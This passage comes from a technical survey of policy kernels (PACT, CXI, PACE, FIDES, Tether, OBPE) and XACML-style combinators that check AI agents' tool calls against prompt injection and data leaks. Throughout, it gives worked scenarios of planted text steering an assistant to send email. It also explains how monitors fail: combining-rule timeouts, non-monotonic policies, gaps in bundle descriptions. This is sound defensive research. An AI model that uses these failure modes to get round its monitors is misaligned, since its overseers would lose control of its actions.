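5. Otherwise a language model classifies it, and it gets a cautious label if the model's confidence is low.

Suppose planted text in Ben's notes supplies a stranger's address. If the kernel traces the address to the notes, rule 3 gives the address the notes' untrusted label, and if it doesn't, rule 4 still makes the address untrusted. The last rule uses a language model in the decision again, but only for arguments that carry no authority.

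The name of an argument isn't enough to determine whether it carries authority, so PACT needs a separate description of each tool:

| Argument | What it might be | Cautious treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `query` | search text, or a command that changes a database | decide for each tool, and fail closed if the call changes data |
| `filter` | a selector, or ordinary content | require the tool's schema |
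| `path` | the target of the action, or just a piece of text | treat as a target in file operations |
| `id` | a selector, or a trusted reference | keep the origin of the tool that produced it |

Matching shows where a value occurs, but the model may have chosen the value for another reason. Suppose Ana writes "Mail the summary to Carla, but leave dan@example.com out of it", and a line in the notes leads the model to mail Dan. His address appears in Ana's message, so the first rule labels it trusted. A grant that allows only Carla as the recipient would still stop the email, but one that allows anyone Ana mentions would not.

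CXI uses a stricter definition. It treats an argument as untrusted if untrusted text influenced the choice of its value, even when every character comes from a trusted source. The kernel can't determine this from the finished call, so CXI controls how the model produces the sensitive arguments. With an open model, it generates each one separately, using a prompt that contains only trusted material and values approved for that argument, and reuses no saved computation from a prompt that included untrusted text. With a closed model, one request extracts facts of fixed types from the untrusted text, and another request, which never includes that text, fills in the argument.

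Santos-Grueiro presents the first method as a reference standard. His tests on open models covered narrower properties, such as whether the model could attend directly to untrusted text while writing a sensitive argument. For closed models, he can show what the application sent but not what happened inside the provider's system.

### The label a call would produce

The argument labels don't cover data that the tool fetches. One of APPA's test tools, `share_legal_packet`, reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The request names only a document and a recipient, and neither is secret.

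Kravchenko and colleagues use this tool to argue that the kernel should check the label a call would produce. Suppose that everything the agent has read so far may go to both insiders and outsiders, that only insiders may read the ledger, and that the recipient is an outsider. A kernel that checks the current context label makes this comparison:

- current readers: {insiders, outsiders}
- the recipient is among them, so the call passes

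The tool then reads the ledger and mails it. The kernel raises the context label when the result comes back, but the ledger has already gone. A prospective check first adds the label that the tool declares for its reading:

- readers after the call: {insiders, outsiders} ∩ {insiders} = {insiders}
- the recipient is not among them, so the kernel denies the call before the tool reads anything

The kernel checks label(context) ⊔ label(what the tool will read) instead of label(context) alone. One example is enough to prove that checking only label(context) can miss a leak.

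FIDES checks its policies before it accounts for what the tool may have read, so its two basic policies would allow this call if Ana's own request had prompted it. Splitting the tool into one that reads and one that mails would also solve the problem, because the read would raise the label before the agent could propose the mail. But a kernel often has to work with tools that someone else designed.

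The prospective check depends on the accuracy of the tool's declaration. APPA checks the actual result again before adding it to the context, which can keep undeclared data from the model but can't recall an email that contained such data. If a call would make the context label more restrictive, APPA holds the call until the agent explicitly accepts the restriction. This gives the agent notice before it loses the ability to email outsiders.

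### Trusted action and permitted flow

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the policy for a tool as a set of highest permitted labels, one for the decision to call it and one for each argument. A call passes if

label(decision) ≤ limit(decision), and label(argument i) ≤ limit(argument i) for every i.

The decision's label is the label of the context in which the model chose the call. The trust and secrecy rules from Costa and colleagues fit this form, and Kolluri and colleagues call them trusted action and permitted flow. With each label written as a pair of trust and readers, they are:

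- **Trusted action:** label(decision) ≤ (trusted, ∅), and label(a) ≤ (trusted, ∅) for each argument a that must be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** label(data sent) ≤ (untrusted, R), where R is the set of recipients.

The empty set of readers is the highest confidentiality label, so any data meets the confidentiality condition of trusted action, and only the trust condition can fail. Permitted flow allows any level of trust, so its condition reduces to R ⊆ readers(data sent).

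Costa and colleagues first state the trusted-action policy for the call and all its arguments together, which would block every summary of Ben's notes. Setting a separate limit for each argument lets the policy exempt the body argument, as in the FIDES example with hidden variables.

For a tool that sends data, the kernel can require one policy, either, or both:

| Requirement | What the kernel denies |
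|---|---|
| Permitted flow only | every call that sends data to someone who may not read it |
| Trusted action only | every call that untrusted data may have prompted |
| Either one | only calls that fail both policies |
| Both | calls that fail at least one |

Permitted flow alone still lets planted text cause an email, but only to people entitled to read the email's contents. Secret data can still go to someone who isn't entitled to it under trusted action alone, but only if no untrusted data influenced the choice. The latter is a form of robust declassification, in which an attacker cannot influence when the system relaxes a secrecy rule.

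Kolluri and colleagues require a call that sends data to pass at least one of the two policies, since a leak caused by an injection fails both. They require other calls with real consequences, such as deleting a file, to pass the trusted action policy, and they always allow calls without such consequences. Requiring both policies gives outgoing data the strongest protection, but it also blocks Ana's email as soon as the main model has read Ben's notes directly.

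### Why the kernel needs both labels and grants

Four emails from Ana's assistant show how permitted flow and the grant to mail Carla can disagree:

| Proposed email | Who may read the contents | Permitted flow | Grant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the notes, to Carla | Ana, Ben, Carla | passes | passes | allow |
| Summary written after reading the notes and the budget, to Carla | Ana, Ben | fails | passes | deny |
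| Summary of the notes, to Ben, at an email's suggestion | Ana, Ben, Carla | passes | fails | deny |
| The budget, to a stranger | Ana, Ben | fails | fails | deny |

A kernel with only grants would send the second email, and one with only the flow check would send the third. A kernel with both sends only the email Ana asked for.

The trusted action policy would also stop the third email, because untrusted text prompted it, but the policy can't replace the grant. If the notes stay in a hidden variable and the model confuses Carla with Ben, both label policies allow the email and only the grant stops it.

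A narrower grant can't always replace the labels either. Denying the agent access to the budget would prevent the second email, but Ana may want the agent to check the notes against the budget and then email Carla a summary of the notes alone. The grant doesn't restrict the email's body, so only the labels can keep the budget's figures out of it. Because of label creep, though, the agent has to write the summary in isolation from the budget.

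### Conditions on history

Some rules concern the order or number of actions, which labels cannot record. Joins ignore both, since a ⊔ b = b ⊔ a and a ⊔ a = a. APPA therefore keeps a log of completed effects. If E is the set of effects in the log, a tool's policy can include two kinds of condition:

- prior(k): k ∈ E, so effect k must already have happened.
- no_prior(k): k ∉ E, so effect k must not have happened yet.

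In one of APPA's test tasks, the agent is asked to mail contract terms to a client, and the policy requires the agent to record a pre-clearance ticket first. In another, the agent is asked to send a release announcement to two addresses, but the policy permits only one such email, so the kernel has to deny the second. Ana's limit of one email to Carla could be written as no_prior(mailed_carla). Costa and colleagues mention that FIDES could also check conditions on the labeled history of a run, though their paper focuses on the latest action.

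APPA adds an effect to the log only when the tool reports success. This is cautious for `prior`, because a failed attempt to record a ticket doesn't count as a ticket, but it is permissive for `no_prior`. If the mail server sends the message and then times out, the log contains no email to Carla, and the kernel may allow a second one. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reconciling the log with the outside service, or giving each request an identifier that the service can use to discard duplicates. ToolFence avoids the duplicate by keeping the use reserved, but this sometimes blocks a retry when the first email never went out.

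The log also covers any branches the agent starts, even though each branch has its own label, so an agent can't get around a one-email limit by sending the second email from a branch and then discarding the branch.

The simplest way to combine the grant, label and history checks in step 7 is to allow the call only if they all pass. Policies that conflict need more complex rules.

### How CXI ties its checks to one call

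Even after a call passes every check, the kernel could run the wrong call if the arguments change after the check or if approval for one call carries over to another. CXI guards against this with a manifest, a record of what the kernel is about to approve. The manifest contains the tool, the operation, the sensitive arguments, the payload, the task, the policy version, the state of the target system and a number that is never reused. CXI computes a digest of the manifest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the manifest changes.

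For example, an agent that repairs failed software builds reads a build log, which an attacker may be able to influence, and proposes a change to the code. CXI requires three kinds of authority for the same manifest.

The first is authority over each sensitive field. The log may legitimately identify the file that needs fixing, so trusted code can check that the path is valid in the repository and issue a typed release for it. This release permits the value only in the `file_path` argument. The log's contents cannot determine which tool is called, and the word "approved" in the log cannot fill the field that records approval. CXI requires that everything influencing a field be allowed to do so, and that at least one of those influences authorize the actual value. For example, Ana's contact list might be allowed to influence the recipient field, while only her request authorizes Carla as the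 recipient.

CXI also requires authority over the effect. A patch depends on the log and can't be reduced to a simple type, so trusted code works out what the patch would do to the current version of the repository and authorizes exactly that change. Applying the same patch to a different version counts as a different effect and needs new authorization. For a database command, the authorization covers the parsed statement, its parameters, the role it runs under and the data it may write.

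Finally, the call itself needs authority to happen. Without this requirement, text in the log could prompt the agent to repeat a change that was legitimate the first time. CXI uses a one-use capability tied to the manifest's digest. Spending it yields a lease, and the tool runs only with that lease. In short, for a manifest m:

Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

Santos-Grueiro compared the full CXI system with partial versions on 20 constructed attacks. Checking the sources of arguments by role stopped 12, and field-specific capabilities without a record of spent calls stopped 10. A version that kept such a record and separated the reading and writing of fields, but did not check authority over each field, stopped 8. CXI stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate calls in the set. He built the attacks to exercise particular mechanisms, so the counts show that the mechanisms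 cover different failures but are little evidence of how common those failures are. The partial versions aren't implementations of PACT, FIDES or any other published system.

CXI cannot determine whether an authorized patch is good. If the trusted code that examines patches fails to detect a dangerous change, CXI will execute it.

### How PACE ties its checks to one call

PACE represents the run as a graph of data, operations and resources, with edges for the flows it has recorded. Before each call, it searches for paths from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect of that call, then for the lowest-weight set of edges whose removal would break all such paths. PACE can't change past calls, so it can only remove edges that belong to the current call. It must either block the call or neutralize every argument that one of the paths reaches. Redacting or rewriting an argument rarely counts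 as breaking a path when the model chose the call, so PACE usually blocks it.

A separate check expands the call into its concrete effects and compares them with capabilities derived from the user's authenticated request. It has nine requirements:

- A capability covers the effect.
- The arguments have the right types.
- The operation and the party acting are permitted.
- The data may go to its destination.
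- Any lasting change is permitted.
- Delegated authority has only become weaker.
- Enough budget remains.
- The request and the recorded events are still current.
- The kernel still has a point at which it can intervene.

Each check produces a certificate that records what the check relied on, and a verifier repeats the reasoning from that record. PACE also keeps one version counter for the run's data and another for its policies. If either counter changes before the call runs, PACE cancels the call.

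PACE comes in two versions, however. The proofs about breaking paths apply to PACE-C, which runs a call only if the final form passes the effect check and all the recorded unsafe paths stay broken. The experiments used PACE-P, which is more lenient in three ways:

- It can restore a call that the path check blocked, if the effect check approved it.
- It can apply a predefined repair to a call without checking the repaired version again.
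- It can release a call with reversible effects, no outside recipient and no lasting change, even if the authorization or budget check failed.

Suppose that Ana asks her assistant to forward Ben's notes to Carla word for word, and that PACE classes outgoing mail as unsafe. The email's body matches an untrusted value, so a path runs from the notes to the email. PACE-C would block the email. PACE-P could restore it because Ana's request covers it, but the path would remain, and the proof about paths would no longer apply to this call. The attack rates reported for PACE therefore describe PACE-P, the more lenient version.

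PACE finds the source of an argument by matching it against recorded values. It also searches for protected values in a fixed list of encodings, but not for paraphrases or translations. A summary is new text, so it may match nothing. *PACE* shows that the graph contains the real flow only under conditions that exclude such recomposed text. The context label is coarser but safer here, because it applies to the summary however it is worded.

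CXI and PACE both connect the evidence to one exact call, and differ most in what happens if the call changes afterwards:

| | CXI | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the call | manifest and its digest | snapshot of the arguments, with an identifier for the attempt |
| Evidence about influence | permitted influences on each sensitive field | recorded paths in a graph |
| Permission to run | one-use capability tied to the digest | capability derived from the user's request |
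| The call changes after the check | rejected until it has new authorization | PACE-C rechecks the final call; PACE-P may run a repaired call without a recheck |
| The policy or the recorded state changes | the manifest no longer matches | the version counters no longer match, and PACE cancels the call |

CXI's rule is safer for emails and payments, because a small repair to an address can send the message or money to a different person. Restoring and repairing calls makes PACE-P more useful, but its users have to trust each repair rule. PACE's protection against outdated decisions works only within a single process. The paper specifies one-time tokens and durable reservations for distributed systems, but the evaluated version doesn't include them.

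### Recording the outcome

After the tool has run, the kernel labels the result and updates the context, the log and the grant. These records must be accurate because the next decision depends on them. PACE records a blocked call as never having run. If a call was sent but returned no result, PACE keeps the proposed flow in the graph, since the call may have taken effect. Each returned value normally gets a new identifier, so the kernel can recognize the value if it later appears as an argument.

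Text that is harmless in one place may become dangerous when another program reads it. CXI lets an agent quote a line from a build log in a comment, where the line has no authority. If a bot later reads the comment and can act on it, CXI treats the line as untrusted input again.

The agent's final answer also carries data out of the run. Costa and colleagues assume that answers to the user are inconsequential and check only tool calls. That assumption holds for Ana, who may read both the notes and the budget. APPA and PACE check the final answer too. If Carla used an assistant that could open the budget, it could give her the figures without sending any email, and a kernel that checked only tool calls would not block that answer.

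## Combinators: turning several policies into one verdict

If every check returns a yes or a no, the kernel can allow a call only when all of them pass. But in Ana's company, the security team, the legal department and Ana may each write policies, and most of these will apply to only some calls. The kernel then needs a combinator, an operation that builds one policy from several.

### Two more answers

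Suppose that three rules govern the assistant's email:

- **Grant rule:** allow an email that Ana's grant covers.
- **Secrecy rule:** deny an email if a recipient may not read its contents.
- **Attachment rule:** deny an email with an attachment over 20 MB.

The assistant proposes to email Carla the summary it wrote after reading both the notes and the budget, with no attachment. The grant rule allows this, the secrecy rule denies it, and the attachment rule doesn't apply. If the kernel treated "doesn't apply" as approval, a rule about file sizes could approve an email that nobody had authorized. Treating it as denial would block every email without a large attachment. The attachment rule therefore has to be able to return a third result, "not applicable".

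Evaluation can also fail. If the secrecy rule has to look up Carla's access rights and the company directory doesn't respond, the rule applies but has no result. Rules therefore need a fourth possible answer, an error.

XACML, an access-control standard from the industry consortium OASIS, has all four, under the names Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. Version 3.0, since followed by a draft of version 4.0, has no mathematical definition of what a policy means. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) provides one for FACPL, a language modelled on XACML.

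The distinction between "not applicable" and "error" affects security. *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications* (Margheri, Pugliese and Tiezzi, 2015) describes a simplified FACPL in which a rule does not apply if its condition depends on missing information, while a value of the wrong type causes an error. Suppose a rule denies email to anyone whose employer is not Ana's. If a contact's record has no employer field, the rule doesn't apply and can't block the email. A policy author who wants missing information to count against a call has to write that into the rule.

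### The combining algorithms

XACML calls its combinators combining algorithms. Leaving errors aside for the moment, five of them work like this:

- **Deny-overrides:** deny if any rule denies. Otherwise, allow if any rule allows.
- **Permit-overrides:** allow if any rule allows. Otherwise, deny if any rule denies.
- **First-applicable:** take the rules in the order listed and return the first allow or deny.
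- **Deny-unless-permit:** allow if any rule allows. Otherwise, deny.
- **Permit-unless-deny:** deny if any rule denies. Otherwise, allow.

For the email to Carla, the three rules return allow, deny and not applicable. The table gives the combined result for two orders of the rules, and for a different call to which no rule applies:

| Algorithm | Grant rule listed first | Secrecy rule listed first | No rule applies |
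|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | deny | deny | not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | allow | allow | not applicable |
| First-applicable | allow | deny | not applicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | allow | allow | deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | deny | deny | allow |

Deny-unless-permit allows the email despite its cautious-sounding name, because a single allow outweighs any number of denials. It blocks only calls that no rule allows. To block a call when any rule denies it or no rule applies, an author can combine the rules with deny-overrides, then wrap the result in deny-unless-permit, which turns anything other than an allow into a denial.

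First-applicable suits lists that put exceptions before a general rule, but someone who reorders the list can change the verdict without editing any rule.

FACPL also has two consensus algorithms. Weak consensus returns an error if some rules allow a call and others deny it. Strong consensus allows a call only if every rule allows it, so the attachment rule's lack of a decision would be enough to stop it from allowing the email to Carla. Both algorithms return an error for that email.

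The order of policies can matter even when it doesn't change the verdict. XACML and FACPL let a policy attach obligations to a decision, which are extra actions such as writing a log entry or notifying someone. Deny-overrides can stop at the first denial, in which case it doesn't collect obligations from the remaining policies. If one policy notifies Ana of a denial and another notifies the security team, only one of them may be notified. FACPL lets the author choose between stopping early, which is faster, and evaluating every policy so that no obligation is missed.

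### When a rule fails

Under deny-overrides, if one rule denies a call, the verdict is deny regardless of what a failed rule would have returned. So that the combiner can work out whether an error could change the verdict, XACML 3.0 records what each failed rule might have decided: Indeterminate{D} for a possible deny, Indeterminate{P} for a possible permit, and Indeterminate{DP} for either.

A message on the OASIS mailing list explains the idea for deny-overrides by ranking the answers:

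possible permit < permit < possible deny < deny

The highest-ranked answer that any rule returns determines the outcome. If the grant rule allows the email and another allow rule fails, the email still goes out, because the failed rule could only have allowed it or not applied. If the secrecy rule fails instead, the result is an error, which the final standard marks {DP} because the correct answer could have been deny or permit.

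The other algorithms treat a failed secrecy rule differently. Permit-overrides and deny-unless-permit allow the email, as they would have even if the rule had worked and denied it. Permit-unless-deny also allows the email, but a working secrecy rule would have blocked it, so an attacker who could make the directory time out could get the budget figures through. First-applicable returns an error when it reaches the failed rule, unless an earlier rule has already decided.

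Combining algorithms with the same name can handle errors differently. In older versions of XACML, deny-overrides turned an error into a denial when it combined policies, but could return an error when it combined the rules within one policy.

XACML and FACPL leave the handling of "not applicable" and "error" to the enforcement point, the component that lets a request through or stops it. Margheri, Masi and colleagues illustrate the risk with a policy for electronic prescriptions. Its three rules, combined with permit-overrides, let doctors read and write prescriptions and let pharmacists read them. If a pharmacist asks to write a prescription, no rule applies, so an enforcement point that permits whatever the policy doesn't deny would allow it.

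Margheri and colleagues offer two fixes. The policy author can switch to deny-unless-permit, or keep permit-overrides and add a rule that denies everything. Both stop the pharmacist. If one of the three original rules fails and none allows the request, deny-unless-permit denies it, while permit-overrides combines the error with the catch-all denial and returns an error, which again leaves the decision to the enforcement point. For a kernel, deny-unless-permit is safer at the outermost level.

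### Keeping conflict apart from silence

None of XACML's four answers means two policies disagree. Deny-overrides and permit-overrides settle a disagreement without reporting it, and weak consensus reports it as an error. Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, proposed a policy language called PBel whose four answers are grant, deny, conflict and gap. A gap means the policy doesn't cover the request. The answers come from a logic Belnap designed for inconsistent and incomplete information. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) interprets them the same way, with a gap as "not applicable".

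The four answers form a lattice in two different ways:

- The **truth order** ranks them by permissiveness. Deny is at the bottom and allow at the top, with conflict and silence between them and incomparable.
- The **knowledge order** ranks them by how much information they contain. Silence is at the bottom and conflict at the top, with allow and deny between them and incomparable.

Merging two policies means taking the join of their answers in the knowledge order. Allow merged with silence is allow, and allow merged with deny is conflict. Separate operators then replace conflict or silence with a definite answer. As long as no rule fails, this is enough to rebuild the standard algorithms:

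| Algorithm | In Belnap's logic |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | merge, then turn conflict into deny |
| Permit-overrides | merge, then turn conflict into allow |
| First-applicable | use each policy only where all earlier ones are silent |
| Deny-unless-permit | merge, then turn conflict into allow and silence into deny |

Splitting the work into these steps lets a policy writer postpone a decision until all the information is available. Bruns and Huth discuss a city that wants to combine the policies of two libraries. One lets the public use its coatroom. The other has no coatroom, so its policy gives no answer, which leaves a gap. If each library turns its gaps into denials before the merge, the combined result is a conflict, which a cautious city resolves to a denial. If the city merges the policies first and removes any remaining gaps afterwards, the result is allow.

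Ana's company could make the same mistake. If the policy for shared files denies every call it doesn't mention, and deny-overrides combines it with the mail policy, the assistant can't send any email.

Conflict and silence also need different remedies. A conflict means that two policy authors disagree about a call and have to settle it. Silence means that nobody has written a rule for the call, perhaps because the tool is new. A kernel that immediately turns both into a denial may be just as secure, but its log doesn't show which one caused the denial.

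PBel has queries that let an author check, before deployment, whether a policy could ever return a conflict or leave a gap. It also has restricted versions whose grammar rules out conflicts, gaps or both. The conflict-free version suits a department that writes rules only for its own tools, since gaps are normal in a policy that others will complete. Bruns and Huth prove that the full language can express every way of computing one answer from several, including a majority vote, and that each restricted version can do the same within its own set of answers.

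None of the four values in Belnap's logic represents a failed evaluation. XACML reports such a failure as Indeterminate, which Bruns and Huth's earlier work treated as a conflict. *The Logic of XACML* (2011) objects that an Indeterminate result is not a conflict and that treating it as one can produce a denial. In the truth order, the meet of conflict and silence is deny, so an error combined in this way with a rule that doesn't apply would become a denial, whereas XACML's deny-overrides would still report the error. A kernel that reported disagreements, gaps and failures separately would need five values.

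### How Tether combines policies

Tether, the shell-agent monitor developed mainly at Google DeepMind, is simpler. A complete policy returns only allow or deny, and there are just two ways to attach one policy to another. The policy language needs no error value because every stored item has at least a default label, so each condition is either true or false.

A rule in Tether has the form "on this kind of action, if this condition holds then allow, else deny". It makes no decision about other kinds of action. If the condition is false, the rule denies the call, whereas in XACML an allow rule with a false condition doesn't apply. Deny-overrides then combines the rules within a policy, so when two rules cover the same kind of action, a call is allowed only if it satisfies both. A policy author who wants to permit uploads that are public or go to an approved host has to join the two conditions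 with "or" in a single rule.

Sistla and colleagues order whole policies by permissiveness. Policy A is below policy B if, in every state, B allows everything A allows. (The printed definition has "if and only if" where it needs "implies", which would make only identical policies comparable.) The policy that denies everything is at the bottom, and the one that allows everything is at the top. A higher policy is more permissive, whereas a higher taint label is more restrictive. The meet of two policies allows only what both allow, and the join allows what either allows.

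The keyword `require` takes the meet with another policy. The keyword `grant`, which has nothing to do with the grants that Ana's kernel issues, uses the join, but only where no local rule matches. For a state S and an action a, the verdict is:

```
verdict(S, a) = local(S, a) ⊓ required_1(S, a) ⊓ ... ⊓ required_n(S, a)

local(S, a) =
  deny                                   if any matching local rule denies
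  allow                                  if a local rule matches and none denies
  default ⊔ granted_1(S, a) ⊔ ...        if no local rule matches
```

`grant` is confined to the last line of a policy because, if it were an ordinary join over the whole policy, a granted policy could overrule a local denial. A policy may refer only to policies that come before it, so references can't be circular and evaluation always ends.

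Tether's real policies concern files and network traffic, but one for Ana's tools might look like this:

```
policy assistant:
  require secrecy      # denies email to anyone who may not read it; default allow
  grant calendar       # allows changes to Ana's own events; default deny
  rule on send_email(to): if to in AnaContacts then allow else deny
  default deny
```

It gives these verdicts:

| Proposed call | Local rule | Default or `grant` | Required policy | Verdict |
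|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a summary of the notes to Carla | allows | not used | allows | allow |
| Email budget figures to Carla | allows | not used | denies | deny |
| Email a public web page to a stranger | denies | not used | allows | deny |
| Move one of Ana's events | none matches | allows | allows | allow |
| Delete a file | none matches | denies | allows | deny |

Even if the calendar policy also allowed email to anyone, the email to the stranger would fail, because a local rule matches it and Tether then ignores granted policies.

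The problem of the two libraries can recur here. Each required policy applies its own default before the meet, so a policy with no matching rule still contributes an allow or a deny. If the secrecy policy denied by default, Ana could never move an event, because that policy has no rule about calendars. Required policies that cover only some actions therefore need to allow by default, and any general denial has to be in the policy that requires them.

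The policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments follows this pattern. It has 24 rules in four parts joined by `require`. Each part allows by default, and so does the whole policy, so an action that no rule mentions goes ahead. The policy doesn't use `grant`, so the experiments provide no evidence of how well `grant` works in practice.

### Four properties proved in Lean

Sistla and colleagues used Lean, the proof-checking program, to prove four properties of every policy in the language:

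- **Adding local rules cannot undo a local denial.** If a local rule denies an action, the policy still denies it after someone adds more local rules.
- **Nothing can bypass a required policy.** If a required policy denies an action, so does the whole policy, whatever its local rules, default and granted policies.
- **Order does not matter.** Rearranging the local rules, the required policies or the granted policies never changes a verdict.
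- **A denied action leaves the state unchanged.** It alters no label and does not raise the agent's privileges.

All four properties follow fairly directly from the definitions. The proofs are still useful because the prototype evaluates policies by running the Lean definition of the language itself, so no separate implementation could differ from the one proved correct. But the properties do not show that a particular policy is good, and the last one covers only the monitor's own records, so the agent may still learn that its action failed and change its plans.

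The guarantee about added rules has an important limit, because it protects only denials that come from a matching rule. In Ana's policy, no rule covers `read_file`, so the default prevents the assistant from opening the budget. Suppose that a colleague adds this rule:

```
rule on read_file(path): if path in SharedFolder then allow else deny
```

The budget is in the shared folder, so the assistant can now read it. No proved property has failed, because no rule had denied the read before.

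The first local rule for a kind of action may permit an action that both the default and the granted policies deny. Each later rule for the same kind can only narrow what the policy allows, because an action must satisfy all the rules that match it. Reviewers of a change should therefore check first rules, new uses of `grant` and edited conditions most carefully. A prohibition that must still hold after future additions belongs in a required policy, which no local rule can override.

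### When more taint turns a denial into permission

Sistla and colleagues call their first property "deny-overrides monotonicity". It compares two sets of rules in the same state. A kernel also needs a kind of monotonicity that compares two states under the same rules: raising the context label should never turn a denial into permission. In symbols, for any two context labels T ≤ T′, with everything else in the state equal:

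if the policy allows action a at T′, it also allows a at T.

If a policy lacks this property, an attacker may be able to unlock a call by getting the agent to read something untrusted. Kernels also depend on the property because they often overestimate labels, which is safe only if a higher label never allows a call that a lower one would deny.

A policy has the property if its conditions only ever bound the context label from above. This can be shown in four steps:

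1. Take the condition T ≤ ℓ, where ℓ is a fixed label. If it holds at T′, then T ≤ T′ ≤ ℓ, so it holds at T by transitivity. The same goes for T ⊔ x ≤ ℓ, where x is the label of a file to be uploaded, because T ⊔ x ≤ T′ ⊔ x. A condition that doesn't mention T has the same value at both labels.
2. Suppose two conditions have the property. If both hold at T′, both hold at T, so "and" preserves it. If at least one holds at T′, that one holds at T, so "or" preserves it too.
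3. In Tether, the kind of action alone determines which local rules match. Raising T never makes a rule start or stop matching. If some rules match, the local verdict is the "and" of their conditions. If none match, it is the "or" of the default and the granted policies.
4. A required policy adds another "and". Since policies refer only to earlier ones, the argument can start from policies that refer to no others and work up to the complete policy.

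Negation can break the property at the first step. If T ≤ ℓ holds at the lower label and fails at the higher one, then "not T ≤ ℓ" does the reverse. Two lines are enough to produce a policy that fails:

```
rule on send_email(to): if not (T.trust <= trusted) then allow else deny
default deny
```

An author might write this policy so that the agent can report a suspected injection by email. The policy denies every email while the agent has read only trusted data. Once the agent reads Ben's notes, planted text may be influencing it, yet the policy then allows email to anyone. Limiting the rule to the security team's address would make it much less dangerous, though it would still lack the property.

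Removing the word "not" doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the condition `untrusted <= T.trust` means the same thing here but puts the context label on the right of the comparison. Tether's grammar accepts both forms, so the language does not guarantee this kind of monotonicity, and none of the four Lean properties covers it. The policy from the experiments is monotonic in this sense because its conditions put the context label only on the left and use negation only for facts about names, such as whether a file is outside a list of protected paths.

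In a language with separate deny rules, such as XACML, it also matters whether a condition is in an allow rule or a deny rule. A rule that denies an email if T ≤ public contains no negation, but it can stop applying when the label rises, and an allow rule may then permit the call. To prevent this, raising the label must never make an allow rule's condition true or a deny rule's condition false.

None of this applies to the labels of stored files, where a higher label can rightly permit an action. One rule in the experimental policy lets an agent with sensitive data in its context write to a file outside its workspace only if the file is labelled at least as sensitive. If the file is public, Tether denies the write. But the policy lets the agent copy a sensitive file over the public one, which raises the label, and an agent with a trusted context can then make the write that Tether denied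 before. Tether treats the file as sensitive from then on, so its later checks still protect the contents, except from programs outside its control, such as a web server that was already publishing the file.

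## Policy bundles: what they contain and who may change them

A policy bundle contains rules and the information the kernel needs to apply them. For example, to apply the rule "deny an email if a recipient may not read its contents", the kernel has to know which tools send email, which argument holds the recipients, and who may read the contents. The kernel loads and versions the bundle as one unit. A mistake in any part of it can cause correct rules to fail.

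### The parts of a bundle

A bundle for Ana's assistant might look like this:

```
bundle ana_assistant, version 7, for mail tools 3.2

tools:
  read_email(id)        reads one message
  read_file(path)       reads one shared file
  send_email(to, body)  sends body to every address in "to"; irreversible

initial labels:
  Ana's request         readers: everyone;         trusted
  Ben's notes           readers: Ana, Ben, Carla;  untrusted
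  the budget            readers: Ana, Ben;         trusted
  anything else         readers: nobody;           untrusted

sink limits for send_email:
  to                    trusted
  body                  every recipient must be a reader; any trust

rules:
  allow read_email and read_file
  allow send_email if a grant covers it and the limits hold

default: deny

permitted exceptions:
  Ana may add a reader to the budget for one email
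```

Each part can fail in its own way:

| Part | Possible mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | `send_email` also has a `bcc` field, which the description omits | the kernel never checks the hidden recipients |
| Initial labels | the budget is readable by everyone | its figures may go to Carla |
| Sink limits | `to` accepts untrusted values | an address planted in the notes passes this check |
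| Rules | the email rule doesn't mention the grant | the assistant may mail Ben when Ana named only Carla |
| Default | allow | a newly installed `delete_file` tool runs although no rule covers it |
| Exceptions | Ana doesn't have to confirm the new reader herself | planted text can trigger the exception |
| Version | the mail tool renames `to` as `recipients`, and nobody updates the bundle | the kernel finds no addresses in `to`, so every recipient it checks passes |

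All of these mistakes leave the assistant working normally, so Ana has no reason to report them. If the bundle instead blocked everyone from reading the budget, she would notice the first time she asked for a summary of it.

Tool descriptions are often incomplete. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. Without that structure, a kernel can't distinguish an account number from free text in a result. Someone has to write the missing description and keep it consistent with what the server returns. Millstone and colleagues conclude that these descriptions are part of the security system. They want each one to have a named owner, and they want operators to release it with the policy that depends on it.

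### Owner policy, agent policy and credential

Several parties have a reason to write parts of the bundle. The finance team is responsible for the budget, while the assistant's developer knows what the assistant needs for its job. Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, give such parties unequal powers in a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). It has three layers:

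- **Owner policy.** The party responsible for a data source writes a bundle for that source. Only this policy can make a call eligible to run, so it sets a ceiling for every agent.
- **Agent policy.** The builder of one agent may add restrictions for that agent. This policy can remove permissions but never create them.
- **Backend credential.** The kernel uses this login to call the actual service. It takes no part in the policy decision, but the service will refuse anything the login doesn't cover.

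Write reach(x) for the set of exchanges that x permits, where an exchange includes both the call and the data that comes back. The design then requires:

- reach(owner policy with agent policy) ⊆ reach(owner policy)
- every exchange that takes place ∈ reach(owner policy with agent policy) ∩ reach(credential)

Suppose an agent has to summarize the issues in one engineering project, but its credential can read many projects. The owner policy might let agents list issues and see their summary fields, and the agent policy might then limit this agent to its team's issues, 100 at a time. Together, the two policies narrow the agent's access without requiring a new credential.

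The platform must tell the kernel which agent is calling, because an agent that could choose its own identity could escape its agent policy and do anything the owner policy allows. Even without an attack, the owner policy applies alone if nobody has registered an agent policy, so it must be safe for an agent with no other restrictions.

The guarantee also covers only added restrictions, so a new allow rule in the owner policy can widen what every agent may do.

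### Verdicts that carry filters and masks

OBPE can do more than allow or deny a call. If the budget were a table, the kernel could let Ana's assistant read it but return only the rows for one project, with the salary column removed. When two policies both attach changes like these, the kernel has to combine the changes too:

| Part of the verdict | Combined result |
|---|---|
| Allow, hold for a decision, or deny | the strictest of them |
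| Filter on rows | rows that pass both filters |
| Limit on the number of rows | the lower limit |
| List of visible fields | fields on both lists |
| Mask over free text | no general answer |

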